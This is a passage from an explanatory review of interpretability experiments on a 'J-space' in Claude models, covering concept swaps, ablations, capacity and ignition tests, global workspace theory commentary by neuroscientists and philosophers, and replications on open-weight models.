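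The instruction typically raised the lens score by several standard deviations but moved the probe by about one at most, whereas real examples of the property moved the probe by three to six. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, but "past" still ranked low in the lens. The model can evidently represent the word "Python" without classifying other code as Python, and register the past tense without representing the word "past". However, each probe is only one direction outside the J-space, and the instruction may have changed others.

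A concept that doesn't appear in the readout may still be in the model. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) argues that the lens cannot distinguish a concept the model doesn't hold from one it holds but isn't using, because the lens is built entirely from the effects of states on outputs. As stated, this argument goes too far, because the lens averages those effects over other texts. A concept can therefore appear in the readout without affecting the output at that moment, as "orange" does in the middle of "crookedly".

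A weaker version is plausible. If a model stores an idle concept in a different form from one in use, the lens may detect only the form in use. Gurnee and colleagues cite some support for this from Bogdan and Lindsey, who found that models represent the same name or trait differently depending on whether the text is currently discussing its owner, and that only the "current" form is available when someone asks about it.

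### Unspoken steps

Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the model's answer from 8 legs to 6. Because neither word was in the prompt or the answer, this is evidence that "spider" was more than an association of the kind a text about webs could produce. The model seems to have looked up the number of legs for whatever animal the J-space contained.

Other cases follow the same pattern. When the model was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", it answered with the Chinese word for "big", and its middle layers showed "big" and "bigger" in English. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the vectors for these English words with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". A similar swap changed the rhyme the model was planning for the end of a line of verse, which also changed an earlier word in the line.

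The model read a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, with a statement that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It then had to repeat its last choice or switch, answering with one letter. Both strategies were mentioned in the prompt, but the lens strongly showed only the one that fitted the outcome, such as "repeat" after a happy one. Swapping the relevant contents between the two versions of the prompt reversed the choice in both directions.

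A larger test used 50 factual questions with one unspoken step and replaced that step with a random one from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's first choice in 54% of trials for Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Being the first choice is a stricter criterion than being in the top five.

Swapping the intermediate concept worked about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, so the model was using the animal before it had computed the number. This rules out the explanation that the vector for "ant" contains some of the vector for "6", so that swapping the animals also inserts the answer. If that were true, both swaps should take effect in the same layers.

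Gurnee and colleagues then measured how much the J-space contributes, as they had for report. For each hidden concept, they fitted a probe from the model's states on other prompts, which hinted at the concept in different ways and asked different things about it. The J-space part of a probe typically held 10–15% of its variance. On 90 questions, swapping the J-space parts redirected the answer in 61% of trials, about as often as swapping the lens vectors (60%). Swapping the rest of the probes redirected it in 28% of trials, but only 6% when they held the concept's J-space strengths at their original values.

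The remainder has noticeably more effect here than it did for report, where it had an effect in only 5% of trials. The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that it again works mainly by changing the J-space further on. But holding the J-space fixed both blocks that route and keeps the original concept in place, so that one part of the state stands for China, say, and the other for France. The J-space part may determine the answer when the two conflict, even if the model uses both when they agree. The experiment is strong evidence that the J-space has the larger influence on the answer, but weaker evidence that everything has to pass through it.

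The J-space follows a calculation only up to a point. When Opus 4.5 worked on (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 was at the top of the readout about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. To check these depths, Gurnee and colleagues replaced each number with another, one layer at a time, using differences between average states instead of lens vectors. Replacing 21 changed the answer only around 71%, replacing 42 only around 79%, and replacing 49 only near the end.

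They carried out lens swaps on the same problem in Sonnet 4.5:

| Swap | Calculation that remains | New first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| 21 → 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| "doubled" → "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |
| 4 or 17 → another number | none visible | 49, as before |

The first two rows are good evidence for reasoning, because swapping in 63 gave different answers depending on which number it replaced. If lens vectors only promoted words, 63 would have pushed the model towards saying "63" in both cases. The last row shows that the model adds 4 and 17 outside the J-space, and that only the result appears inside it. This fits the observation that models are bad at describing how they add. If the method never enters the format that the model reports from, the model has to make up an explanation.

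### One concept, many questions

A spider vector that leads to "8" could belong to a pathway that only counts legs. In a workspace, the same vector must also be usable for other questions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore wrote prompts about different attributes of France, such as its capital, language and continent, and applied the same swap to all of them. When they replaced France with China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent.

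The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four questions and four concepts, which gives twelve ordered pairs of concepts per question and 192 trials. The swap made the expected answer the model's first choice in 76 trials, or 40%. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101 trials.

The success rate varied widely by category. Swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in 0 of 48 for number relations at normal strength. Month swaps sometimes worked and animal swaps rarely did, with 34 successes in 96 trials across the two categories. The country results match what a shared format should produce. How to interpret the other results depends on why the swaps failed, and there are several possible explanations.

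The failed swaps may have pushed the model toward the new answer, but too weakly. After a failed swap, the model usually gave the correct answer for the original concept and ranked the expected new answer lower. Doubling the strength made 25 failed trials succeed overall.

The similarity of the lens vectors also affects the size of the push. If the source and the target have strengths a and b, and their vectors v and w have length one, the swap adds (a − b)(w − v) to the state. The length of this change is

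|a − b| √(2 − 2 cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Wang and Reid measured average cosines within each category in Ouro-2.6B, a small open model that runs its 48 layers four times over. Countries had a cosine of 0.36, animals 0.39, numbers 0.64 and months 0.67. For equal strengths, this makes the push about a quarter shorter for numbers than for countries (0.85 against 1.13). In Ouro, animals swapped better than months, as one would expect from the cosines. But number swaps never worked there either, although the number vectors are slightly less alike than those for months, and in Claude months did better than animals. Similarity can only be part of the reason.

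Gurnee and colleagues found that a better predictor was how active the source concept's lens vector was before the swap. Country vectors were the most active and number words the least. If the model barely uses the lens vector for "four" on these prompts, exchanging it for "six" removes almost nothing. They suggest that the model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them in the same general way as the J-space but along directions other than the lens vectors for the number tokens.

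The arithmetic problem somewhat supports the first reading. Swapping 21 or 42, which the model had computed, changed the answer, but swapping 4 or 17, which were in the prompt, did not. So the model can use lens vectors for number tokens, at least for results it has computed. It may not need them for small numbers already in the text.

When swaps fail for concepts with long names, the single-token vocabulary is at least partly responsible. In a test on 112 pairs of concepts, swaps with Jacobian lens vectors succeeded much less often when the name took several tokens, while swaps with template lens vectors remained effective. Gong and colleagues ran swaps with their phrase vectors on five open models, using pairs of prompts that required different concepts. The swaps promoted the other prompt's answer in 27.6% to 60.9% of trials. In all five models, the full exchange gave a higher rate of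 clean swaps than the controls, which only added the new concept or only deleted the old one. A failed swap along a single-token vector is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a shared representation of the concept.

A swap can also fail because of its timing. *MicroLens* (2026) follows a word in Gemma-3-4B until later tokens have read it, which the paper calls the handoff. On a prompt asking for the opposite of "undue", replacing that word with "rural" made the model answer "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. At earlier layers, the lens found nothing recognisable at the word's position. From layer 21 on, later tokens had already read the word, so changing it at its own position no longer affected the answer. No layer worked for the pair "comfortable" and "unfold", because the lens first recognised "comfortable" at layer 23, after the handoff. Gurnee and colleagues swap at every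 token position over many layers, so they avoid missing the handoff, but their swaps can still fail if the lens recognises a concept only after the model has used it.

The country results are hard to explain without some shared representation, but 76 out of 192 isn't enough to show that most of the model's knowledge is organised this way.

### What works without the J-space

The remaining property is selectivity. If every task relied on the J-space, it would be hard to tell a workspace from an ordinary stage of processing. Gurnee and colleagues looked for pairs of tasks that need the same piece of information but use it differently.

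In one experiment, the information was the language of a passage, which the text never names, and the swap replaced the true language with another. In a second experiment, the information was the line width of a passage, and the swap changed every count in the forties to the matching count in the sixties. The table gives one example of each.

| Task | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
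| Name the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |
| Say how many characters a line has | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
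| Continue the passage with line breaks | Breaks at about the right width | The same |

Across eight passages in the language experiment, answers to direct questions and inferences followed the swap almost every time, while the other two tasks hardly changed. The language's name appeared in the readout about equally often in all four tasks. So a concept can be in the J-space without being used for the task, which is another reason not to treat a readout as evidence of use.

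In the language experiment, Gurnee and colleagues made the swap at the tokens of the question but not in the passage. The model can still attend directly to the passage's Spanish words, which contain far more information about how to continue the text than the label "Spanish" does. The result shows that the model doesn't need the label at the question to write Spanish, but the experiment didn't test what the J-space contributes while the model reads the passage.

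The line-width experiment, with eleven passages, doesn't have this problem, because the swap covered every position. It also shows that the same information can be in the J-space during one task and absent during another. When the model only had to continue the text, numbers were almost absent from the readout. In the example from the table, they appeared at twenty positions when the question asked for the width, and at even more when it asked for the first letter, although the model never wrote a number in that case. The lens can therefore detect a line width when there is one in the J-space, which makes it harder to blame the empty readout on the lens.

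A third experiment is based on reasoning from psychology. People can give a primed answer without being aware of what primed it, so researchers treat the ability to avoid that answer as a sign of conscious processing. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences that imply a country without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, which implies France. They asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one, and kept the 63 items on which it did both reliably.

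They then removed the vector for the implied concept from the early workspace layers (38% to 54% of the depth). The model was almost as likely as before to name the concept when told to, but about five times as likely to say it when told to avoid it. Removing the vector from the late workspace layers (75% to 92%) made the model less likely to say the concept under either instruction. Removing the vector for another concept from the same category had a much smaller effect on avoidance. The early representation seems to help the model avoid saying the word, while the late one seems to help it say the word.

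Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space as a whole to test its role beyond selected examples. At each position, they removed the ten most active lens vectors, except those for the most likely next tokens. Light, medium and heavy versions of this ablation covered different ranges of layers. Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on the two-step factual questions from near-perfect to almost zero, but the model's predictions changed much less at most positions in ordinary text. Where they did change, the model often lost something it had inferred from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name, and produced a fluent but generic continuation.

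They then tried fourteen tasks. Performance held up on five even under heavy ablation: multiple-choice knowledge questions (the MMLU test), picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a given text, judging sentiment and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. On seven others, it fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model: two-step questions, analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher (which shifts each letter a fixed distance along the alphabet), summarising, open trivia questions, translation and writing sonnets.

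The last two tasks used the same school mathematics problems, GSM8K. Ablation hurt the model considerably more when it had to answer at once than when it could write out its reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues say this is because written steps take the place of the J-space. Once a result is written, later positions can retrieve it through attention, so the model never has to carry more than one step silently.

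The design of the ablation may add to this effect. The procedure spares the lens vectors of the model's most likely next tokens, which include an intermediate result that the model is about to write down. If the model answers at once, the same result is an unspoken step and the procedure removes it. Written reasoning would survive better under either explanation, so the comparison does not separate their contributions.

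A similar question applies to the other twelve tasks. The five robust ones mostly need a choice among a few options or a phrase copied from the text, while the seven fragile ones mostly need the model to come up with the content itself. The ablation spares only the next word, so in a summary or a sonnet it may remove ideas the model was going to use a few words later. Some of the damage could therefore be to preparing text rather than to reasoning.

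Ablating ten lens vectors in layers 38% to 54% also made Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 describe their own "stream of consciousness" in much more mechanical, though still fluent, language. Control changes of the same size had little effect. The models' language changed in the same way when they described another person's feelings, so the ablation seems to affect how they write about experience in general, and the result is no evidence that they have any.

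### When to call a task automatic

Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that survive ablation of the J-space "automatic", by analogy with what people do without thinking. They suggest that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space. This definition is convenient, but with it, no result could disprove the claim that the J-space is needed for flexible tasks but not for automatic ones, because any task that survived ablation would count as automatic, however complex it was.

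The word's ordinary meaning doesn't fit the results very well either. Open trivia questions mostly require recalling a fact, which seems as routine as anything in the multiple-choice test, but performance fell sharply on the trivia questions and not on the multiple-choice ones. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their sense of the word only partly matches the human one.

Whether a model still answers correctly after an ablation also depends on how much the researcher removes. In Ouro, Wang and Reid deleted the direction for a single concept during the second of the model's four passes through its layers, and all 42 of its previously correct answers stayed correct. When they deleted ten directions in the same pass, only 6 of the 42 did. The later passes could restore one missing direction but not ten, so the first test alone would have made the second pass look irrelevant. Claude doesn't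 loop, but its later layers may also rebuild what an ablation has removed, or use another part of the state instead. Ten vectors are also fewer than the 25 or so that Gurnee and colleagues usually find active at once.

Ostrow and colleagues showed that the lens is biased towards stable content. Grammar and formatting consist mostly of content that changes with every word, so they seem to run outside the J-space partly because of how the lens selects its vectors. Ablation along those vectors should therefore leave grammar and formatting intact.

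The distinction still means something despite these problems, because for line width and the primed word the researchers had a reason, independent of the ablation, to call one use of the information routine and the other deliberate. Swapping the count changed the answers to questions about it but not the line breaks. The division is less clean for the primed word. Avoiding the word depended on the early workspace layers and naming it hardly did, but naming it still needed the late layers. Gurnee and colleagues also propose a criterion that doesn't involve ablation: the model needs the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to whichever operation the context calls for. Breaking a line at the right width always calls for the same operation, whereas questions about the count could call for many different ones.

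The criterion would be more useful if it predicted which tasks use the J-space, but Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot yet tell this in advance for an arbitrary task. The criterion could be tested by training a model on one type of two-step question until answering it becomes routine. If the criterion is right, the answers should gradually stop depending on the J-space, while answers to questions that combine the same facts in new ways should still depend on it.

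## How far the model's structure matches the theory

The experiments on report, control and reasoning show what the J-space does, but global workspace theory also describes how a workspace is structured. Gurnee and colleagues worked out which layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 could contain a workspace, then looked for three structural features from the theory, which are limited capacity, broadcast and ignition.

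### Where the workspace layers begin and end

For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues measured how similar every token's lens vector is to every other token's, such as "dog" to "cat" and "dog" to "Tuesday". Layers with similar tables of these values arrange the vocabulary in the same way, even if their coordinates differ. Comparing the tables with a standard score, centred kernel alignment, revealed three blocks of layers: roughly the first third, a long middle section and a short one at the end. The boundaries look sharper than they are because the comparison used only 25 evenly spaced layers, and in some models the change is more gradual.

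Four other measures change at about the same depths:

| Measure | First third | Middle layers | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top lens tokens include the model's next token | Almost never | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| How far a few tokens stand out from the rest in the readout (excess kurtosis) | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How often the same token stays on top at nearby positions | About chance | High | Falls towards chance |
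| Share of the residual stream's dimensions that the lens vectors spread over | Small | Large | Larger still |

On this basis, they place the workspace between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. In earlier layers, the lens finds almost nothing. They call the last layers "motor" layers because the lens vectors there mostly drive the next token.

All these measures come from the same averaged Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this average may be too crude in the first third of the layers. If so, that alone could produce all the early signs.

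Another problem with the persistence measure is that the lens is biased towards stable content, as Ostrow and colleagues found. This bias should weaken near the end of the network, where few attention steps remain to carry a state's influence to later positions. Persistence could therefore fall in the last layers partly because the lens selects different content there.

Some evidence doesn't depend on the Jacobian lens. In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens predicts the next token better than the logit lens only because it adds a vector that is the same for every input. So a method with a different aim also extracts little from these states, although it was only trained to predict the next token. Gurnee and colleagues also examined the model's weights directly. They found that the directions individual neurons write to connect more strongly than usual to the attention weights where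 the workspace layers begin, and that these connections return to normal strength soon afterwards. The model does seem to change at this depth, but the change need not be the start of a workspace.

The upper boundary is more arbitrary. Gurnee and colleagues set it after looking at the measurements, and they have no principled definition that separates a workspace representation from a motor one. Next-token predictions sometimes appear in the middle layers too.

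### How much the J-space holds

Gurnee and colleagues first measure capacity by counting the active lens vectors. The median count in the workspace layers is roughly 25, which is also the limit they usually set on the number of vectors. Together, these vectors explain at most 10% of the variance. In the first third of the layers, the count is near zero.

The J-space accounts for a low share of the variance, so most of what the model represents lies outside it. An analysis with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks a model's states down into a large dictionary of features, gave the same result. Excluding features that simply produce the next word, at most about 15% of the features lined up with a few lens vectors. Most of the rest tracked bookkeeping details, such as the first digit of a page range in an academic citation.

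In the theory, a capacity limit means that one content keeps others out. A small share of variance does not establish such a limit, because a small part of the state could in principle carry many concepts at once. To test for a limit, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model comma-separated lists of 80 words. At each comma, they counted how many of the words ranked in the lens's top 25 in at least one workspace layer.

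When the model read a list of unrelated words, the readout contained only about six of the words read so far, however long the list became. If the words all belonged to one category, the readout contained nearly the whole list after the first few words, including words the model had not yet read. After "shark" alone, it contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean".

Much of the gap between 25 and six arises because the two figures measure different things. The 25 are active lens vectors, and several of them can stand for a single idea. The six are separate words, but they are totalled across different layers. In a single layer, at 79% of the depth, only one or two unrelated words were present at a time. The other active vectors may belong to neighbours of those words, or to something that isn't on the list, such as the task.

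In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the separately published text of their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare these figures with the capacity of human working memory, which most estimates put at three or four items. They suggest that the J-space's contents at any moment may be best understood as a single "state of mind". Butlin and colleagues note that the lens misses concepts that have no token of their own, so the true number of concepts could be higher than these figures.

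The lists also didn't require the model to keep the words active, because attention can retrieve a word such as "shark" from its original position if it is needed later. Six is therefore the number the model keeps active by default, and the maximum could be larger. Finding the maximum would require a task that can only be solved by combining several unrelated items in one silent step.

When the category changed, the old words quickly disappeared from the readout. In a list of eight animals followed by eight colours, the readout was mostly colour words after the first colour. In lists made of four 20-word blocks, words stayed in the readout throughout their block and disappeared within a few words of the next block starting. New content seems to replace the old, as it would in a store with room for one topic, but a representation that simply tracked the current topic would behave the same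 way without any competition for space.

### Broadcast, and whether the lens guarantees it

In each layer of a transformer, attention heads copy information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. The contents of the J-space can therefore spread up through the layers and to later positions in the text.

To measure the spread through the layers, Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the next layer's MLP block and compared the length of its output with the output for random directions:

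gain(v) = |MLP(v)| / median of |MLP(u)| over random directions u

Here v and u are unit vectors. The gain of lens vectors was close to 1 before the workspace layers, rose to about 10 within them and fell again at the end. For the directions that single neurons write to, the gain stayed near 1 throughout. The measure is approximate because the block normally receives a whole state, and the rest of that state can change how the block responds to v.

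To study the spread along the text, they scored each attention head on how strongly it amplified lens vectors and how faithfully it copied them (whether "dog" arrived as "dog" rather than another word). They then switched off the 1% of workspace-layer heads that scored highest on both. In the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 lens tokens remained, compared with 86% when they switched off the same number of random heads from the same layers.

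Switching off these "broadcast heads" had a much larger effect on the injection experiment, in which the model has to name a concept that the researchers added during the user's turn. The model's success rate fell from 0.54 to 0.09, whereas switching off random heads did not reduce it. The effect on ordinary text prediction was small. The model's most likely next token changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

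Butlin and colleagues object that the lens should be expected to find influential directions even if each one works through a different mechanism. The lens chooses directions by their effect on the output, and much of that effect has to pass through the layers above. A high gain in the next MLP block could therefore be partly a result of how the lens chooses directions.

The controls only partly address this objection. The neuron directions don't address it, because nobody chose them for their effect on the output. For the attention heads, Gurnee and colleagues also used a randomly rotated copy of the lens vectors, which kept the angles between them. No heads relayed the rotated set nearly as well, so the angles alone don't explain the result. But the rotation also removed the vectors' special effect on the output, which is the property in dispute.

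The autoencoder's features are a better control because the autoencoder learned them by reconstructing states, without regard to the output. Gurnee and colleagues sorted the features by how concentrated their lens scores were on a few tokens. The most concentrated features had the highest gain, while the least concentrated half had a gain near 1. A strong effect on the output can't by itself explain this ordering, because doubling all of a feature's scores doesn't change their concentration. However, the sorting still relied on the lens.

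The first third of the layers also counts somewhat against the objection. The lens selects directions by their effect on the output there too, yet their gain is about 1. Either the method doesn't automatically produce high gain, or the lens fails in those layers. A more direct test would measure the gain of directions that change the output as much as lens vectors do, but spread the change over many unrelated tokens. If their gain were also about 10, the objection would be right.

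The result for the attention heads also follows partly from the method. Naming an injected concept requires the model to carry a lens vector from the user's turn to the reply, and Gurnee and colleagues had picked the heads that copy lens vectors best. But the method doesn't guarantee that 1% of the heads would do most of this copying for a varied set of concepts, so the result is evidence of a shared mechanism. Butlin and colleagues still find it inconclusive, because the heads' scores are averages, and a head could score well while relaying only part of the J-space or relaying it inaccurately.

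To study individual neurons, Gurnee and colleagues divided a sample of autoencoder features into six equal groups by concentration, then found the feature that best matched each neuron's input weights. By chance, each group would contain the best match for about 17% of the neurons. In the early workspace layers, the figure was up to 42% for the most concentrated group and 6% for the least concentrated. For output weights, the preference for concentrated features was strongest in the late workspace layers. So neurons read most from the J-space soon after it forms and write most to it near the end, when much of the writing may prepare the next word.

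### Ignition and competition

In the first draft of their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache objected that the paper had not shown ignition, the abrupt, all-or-nothing entry of a content into the workspace. They proposed presenting a stimulus at graded strengths, or exactly at threshold, and checking whether the J-space's response was all-or-nothing. Gurnee and colleagues added an experiment with ambiguous inputs after this objection, so its result is more convincing than a pattern found in existing data.

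Every token enters the network as a vector called its embedding. The experiment blended the embeddings of two countries, A and B:

e = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A

The blend took the place of a country's name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". There were 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. For each combination, they raised α from 0 to 1 and measured how far the state h had moved from its value for pure B towards its value for pure A:

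share(α) = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / |h(1) − h(0)|²

This share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A, and calculating it doesn't involve the lens. In the early layers, the share rose smoothly with α. From about 38% of the depth onward, it stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched sharply between them at a threshold.

An average can hide what happens on single trials, so they also looked at individual trials using the most ambiguous blend for each pair. In the early layers, most trials had a share near 0.5. About halfway through the network, the J-space part of the state was near 0 or 1 on most trials, while the rest of the state was often still in between. In later layers, both parts represented a single country.

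The switch is abrupt as α changes, but this abruptness develops gradually over the layers. The range of α over which the share went from 10% to 90% shrank steeply between about 21% and 42% of the model's depth, so much of the sharpening happened before the workspace layers begin. The J-space part sharpened somewhat earlier than the rest.

An all-or-nothing result after many layers doesn't require a workspace. Suppose each layer changes a share s into 3s² − 2s³, which moves it slightly towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. A share of 0.40 then becomes 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03 over five layers, while 0.60 rises to 0.97. Each step is smooth, and the calculation uses no shared store. The model also never encountered a blend of two countries in training, so it may just be settling on which word it is reading.

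The experiment tested which of two contents wins, but ignition also concerns whether a content enters the workspace at all. A masked word can fail to reach a person's awareness even when nothing similar competes with it. Varying the contrast of an image, as Dehaene and Naccache suggest, would test this in a model that can process images. The two countries were also possible meanings of a single word, while the theory concerns competition between separate contents from different processors.

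Another experiment comes closer to this kind of competition. Gurnee and colleagues had the model copy a sentence while concentrating on two concepts at once, such as citrus fruits and farm animals. One concept was present in 46% of the places where the other was. The figure was 53% in a control that took the second readout from a different prompt, so the concepts hardly interfered with each other.

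With citrus fruits and the calculation 3² − 2, the overlap was 9%, compared with 29% in the control. The model seemed to divide the tokens between the tasks. In one example, fruit appeared at "ook" in "crookedly" and the answer appeared at the next word, "on". The answer reached the lens's top five somewhere in the reply in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the calculation was the only task.

A calculation competes with other content, but the model can avoid much of the conflict by using different positions. People have no equivalent option, and Dehaene and Naccache think it is unclear whether the model's limits resemble human ones.

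### Can depth stand in for recurrence?

Transformers lack the recurrent loops of the brain's workspace, which Dehaene and Naccache call a key difference. Gurnee and colleagues reply that a network with enough layers can do what a loop does for a limited number of steps. A loop applies the same function F again and again:

h₁ = F(h₀), h₂ = F(h₁), h₃ = F(h₂), …

A stack of layers that each compute F gives the same results as a loop that repeats F, up to as many steps as there are layers. For example, with the rule 3s² − 2s³, five layers and five turns of a loop produce identical numbers. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as a mitigating factor. They add that the model also takes each token it writes as input, which creates a loop through the text.

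The reply is correct about what a transformer can compute, and Claude's mental arithmetic, in which 21 and then 42 appear at successive depths, shows that it does use its layers for serial steps. But depth doesn't provide the feedback to earlier stages that loops provide in the theory, because a layer can use only what lower layers have computed. If the model first recognises at 70% of its depth that a user is in danger, the layers below that depth can't use this fact when they process any later word of the message.

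The loop through the text could carry the fact back to the lower layers, but only once the model starts to write, which is after it has processed the user's message. However long the message is, the chain of steps from its first word to the start of the reply can't be longer than the stack of layers. Anything resembling a workspace therefore has to work without feedback while the model reads the user's text, even if the loop counts as feedback while the model writes its reply.

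The loop that feeds each chosen token back into the model carries little information. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, far less than a residual stream vector can hold. But the model can also use attention to retrieve its states from earlier steps.

Loops also keep content active over a delay. Dehaene and Naccache propose testing for this with a version of trace conditioning. People can unconsciously learn that one stimulus predicts another if the two overlap in time, but the learning depends on conscious access if a gap of a second or two separates them.

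Jack Lindsey of Anthropic adapted this to text. In his sequences, the first word determines the last, and a varying number of distracting words come between them. For example, a sequence that begins with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired the model's prediction of the last word at longer gaps, but not when the two words were adjacent. This suggests that the J-space helps to bridge a delay without a loop. But longer gaps may simply be harder, so the test needs a comparison with an equally hard task that has no gap.

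Recurrent processing theory, a rival account of consciousness, holds that feedback is essential and that a single forward sweep is unconscious however far it travels. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the number of processing steps may matter instead, because the theory's evidence is that conscious perception takes longer than one sweep. That evidence fits either explanation. A looped model such as Ouro, which Wang and Reid studied, could help to test them, because it passes the results of its upper layers back through the lower ones. If blended countries produced the same switch in Ouro as in an ordinary transformer with equally many steps, feedback would not be necessary for at least this sign of ignition.

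The brain stays active at rest, in patterns that sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury disrupt. A transformer computes only when it has input, however many layers it has, so Dehaene and Naccache conclude that it can't reproduce these signatures of consciousness.

### What the neuroscientists and philosophers conclude

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery of the J-space a landmark in consciousness research and consider Claude's organisation "not far from the architecture underlying consciousness in real brains". They see the closest parallels in reportability, limited capacity, wide connections, flexible reuse and the division between deliberate and automatic processing.

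Besides the missing loops, they note that their theory predicts workspace neurons with long-distance connections, concentrated in certain parts of the brain, whereas the J-space consists of directions across ordinary units that also carry everything else. They consider this difference largely irrelevant to whether a machine can process information consciously. They give more weight to differences concerning the self. Claude has no body that occupies a place and signals pleasure or pain, and it forms no lasting memory of events because a conversation doesn't change its connections. They think it probably lacks any sense of being a continuing self.

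The theory defines a workspace by the availability of information, so none of these differences counts against the existence of one. They matter more for what having a workspace would imply. Butlin and colleagues explain that theories like this one were developed by contrasting conscious and unconscious states in people, so they can overlook conditions present in both, such as having a living body. A machine might therefore meet every condition in the theory and still lack something that experience requires. They call the findings the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models from research on model internals, but remain highly uncertain whether the models have experiences.

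On the workspace itself, Butlin and colleagues separate three claims of increasing strength:

- Some of the model's representations are available for report, reasoning and control (a "privileged set").
- These representations form a cohesive whole, with shared mechanisms that govern what enters and what effects it has (a "privileged stream").
- The stream also has the structure that global workspace theory describes, including separate modules that all receive the same broadcast.

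They find strong support for the first claim. For the second, they see signs such as the capacity limits, the broadcast heads and the way one step of a calculation leads to the next. But nobody has yet identified the mechanism that lets a representation into the J-space, so we can't yet tell whether the current contents influence what enters next. Neel Nanda, who wrote the third invited commentary, is also persuaded that the model has a working memory for intermediate results, but he is not persuaded of all the structural details.

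The third claim has the least support. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of separate modules outside the J-space, and without modules it is unclear what "global" broadcast would mean. Many neurons read from the J-space, but many circuits might never do so, and the experiments don't show how much of the model the broadcast reaches.

Six months before these results, Tait, Rode and Bensemann (2026) were more sceptical in *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems*. They rated GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on six markers of a workspace. They use "base model" to mean the network without tools or external memory, whatever its training, and they gave all four base models the same ratings. The table also gives their ratings for Claude with tools and memory, and for CogniPair, a system whose designers built a workspace around language models.

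| Marker | Bare network | Claude with tools and memory | CogniPair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared state that many processes read and write | Partial | Partial | Strong |
| Independent processes that supply and use its contents | Partial | Weak | Strong |
| Selection that holds back the losing candidates | Partial | Partial | Strong |
| Limited number of items | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Persistence with controlled updating | Absent | Partial | Strong |
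| Goals that shape what enters and what the system does | Absent | Weak | Strong |

Tait and colleagues inferred the ratings for the bare network from the general design of transformers, without measuring any model's internal states. They treated the whole residual stream as the candidate workspace, and it has no obvious limit on the number of items it can hold. The J-space is a more selective candidate, and the lens swaps provide the kind of causal evidence they found missing. The experiments on Claude therefore support raising the ratings for the shared state and probably for capacity. However, the capacity marker requires a fixed limit and a rule for what happens under overload, which nobody has found in Claude.

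The ratings for the two markers judged absent, persistence and goals, depend more on definitions. Tait and colleagues don't count rereading a long history as persistence, and a transformer relies on attention to earlier positions for much of its memory. The trace-conditioning result, if it holds up, matters here because it suggests that rereading alone doesn't bridge the gap. For goals, they require a goal state beyond the conditioning that a prompt provides. Instructions change what enters Claude's J-space, but the experiments don't identify a separate state that represents the goal and controls that selection.

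## Replications on other models and simpler explanations

Most of the evidence so far comes from Claude, whose weights Anthropic does not release, so nobody outside the company can fit a lens to it or repeat a swap. But Anthropic has published code for the method, and several groups have applied it to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, an online tool for reading the J-space, covers models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of files on Hugging Face, contains fitted lenses for Qwen models with 4 to 122 billion parameters and for Gemma 3 27B.

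### Nanda's replication on Qwen

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, worked from an advance draft with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They fitted a lens to Qwen 3.6 27B using 25 passages of 128 tokens, whereas Gurnee and colleagues had used 1,000 passages.

The multilingual prompts worked best, with both readouts and swaps succeeding, and the lens also recovered the intended words behind typos. The association scores look poor, but Nanda counts this test as a success because it accepted only one word per prompt and related words ranked high. Swapping a concept the model was about to report had a weak but positive effect, and telling the model to hold a concept in mind had moderate success. The layers again formed blocks, but there were four or five overlapping blocks, compared with three in Claude. The poetry and arithmetic prompts failed, which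 Nanda attributes to possible experimenter error or a weaker model.

On the multi-step factual questions, swapping the unspoken step had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. In Claude, swapping the unspoken step takes effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which was a main reason to think the model looks something up. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy for this test.

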